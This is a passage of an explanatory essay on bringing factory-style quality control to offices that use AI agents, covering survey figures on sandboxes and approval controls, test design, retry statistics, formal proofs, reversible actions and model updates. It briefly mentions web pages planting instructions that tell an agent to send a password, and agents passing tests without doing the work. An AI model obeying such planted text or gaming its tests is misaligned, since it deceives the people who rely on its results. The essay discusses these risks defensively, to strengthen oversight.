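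Most projects had some controls. In 148 projects, the agent could run commands on the computer. Of these, 137 had approval or authorisation controls, but only 103 had a *sandbox*, a closed-off area that limits what a command can affect. The agent's tools could reach passwords and access keys in 155 projects, and 36% of those projects had no specific means of keeping them out of logs and outputs.

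The more serious gap was that a control often covered only one route to an action. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes in 152 projects. For example, an agent might need approval to delete a file when a person is typing to it, but not when it runs automatically overnight. They recommend attaching the control to the action, so it applies whichever route the agent takes.

Testing lagged further behind. Of the projects, 137 had ordinary software tests and 95 had safety or security tests, but only eight tested for hostile instructions, such as a web page containing text that tells the agent to send someone a password. In 45 projects, reviewers judged that outside text could influence later actions, and only one of those had such a test.

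These figures show which controls exist, but not how well they work. A project's sandbox may be leaky, and a project without its own may run on a service that provides one. The reviewers also did not measure how often they would classify the same project the same way. The study is good evidence that coverage is uneven, but it can't show how many errors a sandbox prevents. The researchers also recommend writing, for each dangerous action, a test that fails if somebody removes the control. An office can use these tests, like planted errors, to check whether it would notice if one of its own controls were missing.

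### Automatic tests and machine-checked proofs

An automatic test that takes few resources can run on every item, so it is the closest thing in AI work to a mistake-proofing device in a factory. The refund test in the table would stop every refund larger than the payment, even if such refunds were so rare that a sample would almost never contain one.

But AI work can pass a test without doing the job well. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief second-hand summary, reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions.

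Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Deming's advice about measurement applies to tests too, so an office should try a test on work it knows to be right and on work it knows to be wrong before relying on it.

Retries make a weak test more dangerous. Suppose an agent gets 25% of coding tasks right, and the tests catch 80% of the faulty attempts. Of 100 first attempts, 25 correct and 15 faulty will pass, and 60 will fail. If the agent retries until all 100 tasks pass, with the same odds each time, about 38 of the accepted results will be faulty, even though the dashboard will show a 100% pass rate. An office should therefore record the number of attempts and have people sample the work that passed, especially work that failed many times first.

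Mathematical proofs allow a much stronger check. If someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step, so a long proof is no less certain than a short one. People then only have to read the theorem's statement and definitions to make sure it is the theorem they wanted.

OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October 2026 shows why this is valuable. The release included formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the next day the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Readers can easily miss a sign error, but a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

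Few office tasks have such an exact definition of success, though many have parts that do. A program can confirm that the debits in a set of accounts equal the credits, or that no two payments have the same invoice number, but it can't confirm that the company owed the money.

### Actions that someone can undo

Some changes to the process reduce the harm errors cause without lowering the error rate. An office might keep deleted records for 30 days, hold payments overnight or have the agent save its letters as drafts. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a fault in a data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

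In the earlier example, one item in 5,000 has a $500,000 error, which costs an average of $100 per item. Suppose the office can now reverse an error for $2,000 if somebody notices it within 30 days, and people notice 90% of them in time. The average error then costs 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $51,800, or about $10 per item, even though the agent makes as many serious errors as before.

Being able to undo actions is useful for rare errors because the office doesn't have to find the cause in advance. But it does have to make sure that somebody will notice the error and that the undo procedure works, since a backup nobody has restored may turn out to be empty. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a customer's medical record to a stranger, and those need a check beforehand.

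### Finding out whether a repair worked

Suppose the office adds the rule about order numbers and expects the error rate to fall from 4% to 2.2%. The next week, reviewers find four errors instead of the usual eight. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rule worked, because four or fewer errors would turn up in about 10% of weeks without it. Four weeks of reviews, with 800 checks in total, can give much stronger evidence. The office would expect about 18 errors if the rule worked and 32 if it did nothing, and at the old rate, 18 or fewer would turn up less than 1% of the time.

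A repair made after an unusually bad week can seem to work even if it did nothing. If a manager rewrites the instructions after a week with 12 errors, the next week will have fewer than 12 about 89% of the time even if the new instructions are useless. The same effect would have misled Deming's manager who reprimanded the unluckiest worker.

An office has an advantage over a factory here, because it can give an agent the same task twice. It can keep 500 past tasks with known answers and run them under both the old and the new instructions. Suppose the old instructions produce 20 errors and the new ones produce 11, because they correct 12 of the old errors and introduce three. If the two versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 12 to three would occur about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Somebody should still read the three new errors in case one is serious.

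However, saved tasks can't replace samples of current work. They contain the faults people already know about, and an office that keeps adjusting its instructions to suit the same 500 tasks may get better only at those. Reviewers should add newly discovered faults to the set and keep checking random samples of current work.

### How far the comparison with a factory holds

Deming addressed managers who owned their process, but most users of AI rent the most important part of theirs, the model. They can't retrain it, and a small customer has little chance of persuading the provider to do so. They are more like a buyer dealing with a supplier, and Deming advised buyers to chart each supplier's work and share the results. Users of AI can do this, and can also try a rival model on the same saved tasks, which is far easier than trying a new supplier of engine parts. In the refund example, none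 of the three repairs required access to the model.

Open-ended work is harder to make reliable, because a control chart requires a definition of an error and two good editors may disagree about whether a report is any good. Agents are also weaker at this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Researchers at OpenAI likewise criticised their agents' judgement.

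An office can still separate out the parts of such work that have right answers. It can chart whether the sources in a report exist and whether the figures match them, but a person has to judge whether the argument is sound. Managers may concentrate on the parts they can count, and the agent may then produce reports that are well sourced but that nobody needs.

Professional test builders assume that a capable agent may pass a test without doing the task. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to look for such cases, examines runs by hand, and has several people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a score. An office can't check every refund this thoroughly, but it can keep some of its tests where the agent can't read or edit them.

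After a model update, the office's old average no longer applies, and a carefully worded instruction may affect the new model differently. Where the provider allows it, the office can keep using the old version until it has tested the new one on the saved tasks, and then start a new chart. Repairs outside the model, such as a spending limit, a test that compares two amounts or a 30-day backup, work the same way whichever model is in use, so an office that expects frequent updates should prefer them to elaborate instructions.

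Updates can also make a restriction unnecessary. Success rates on some tasks have doubled in seven months, so an office that measured its agent in March and kept the same limits in October might be paying people to do work the agent could now do well. The office should test the agent on the tasks it has withheld as well as those it has delegated, using copies of past work so that failures do no damage.
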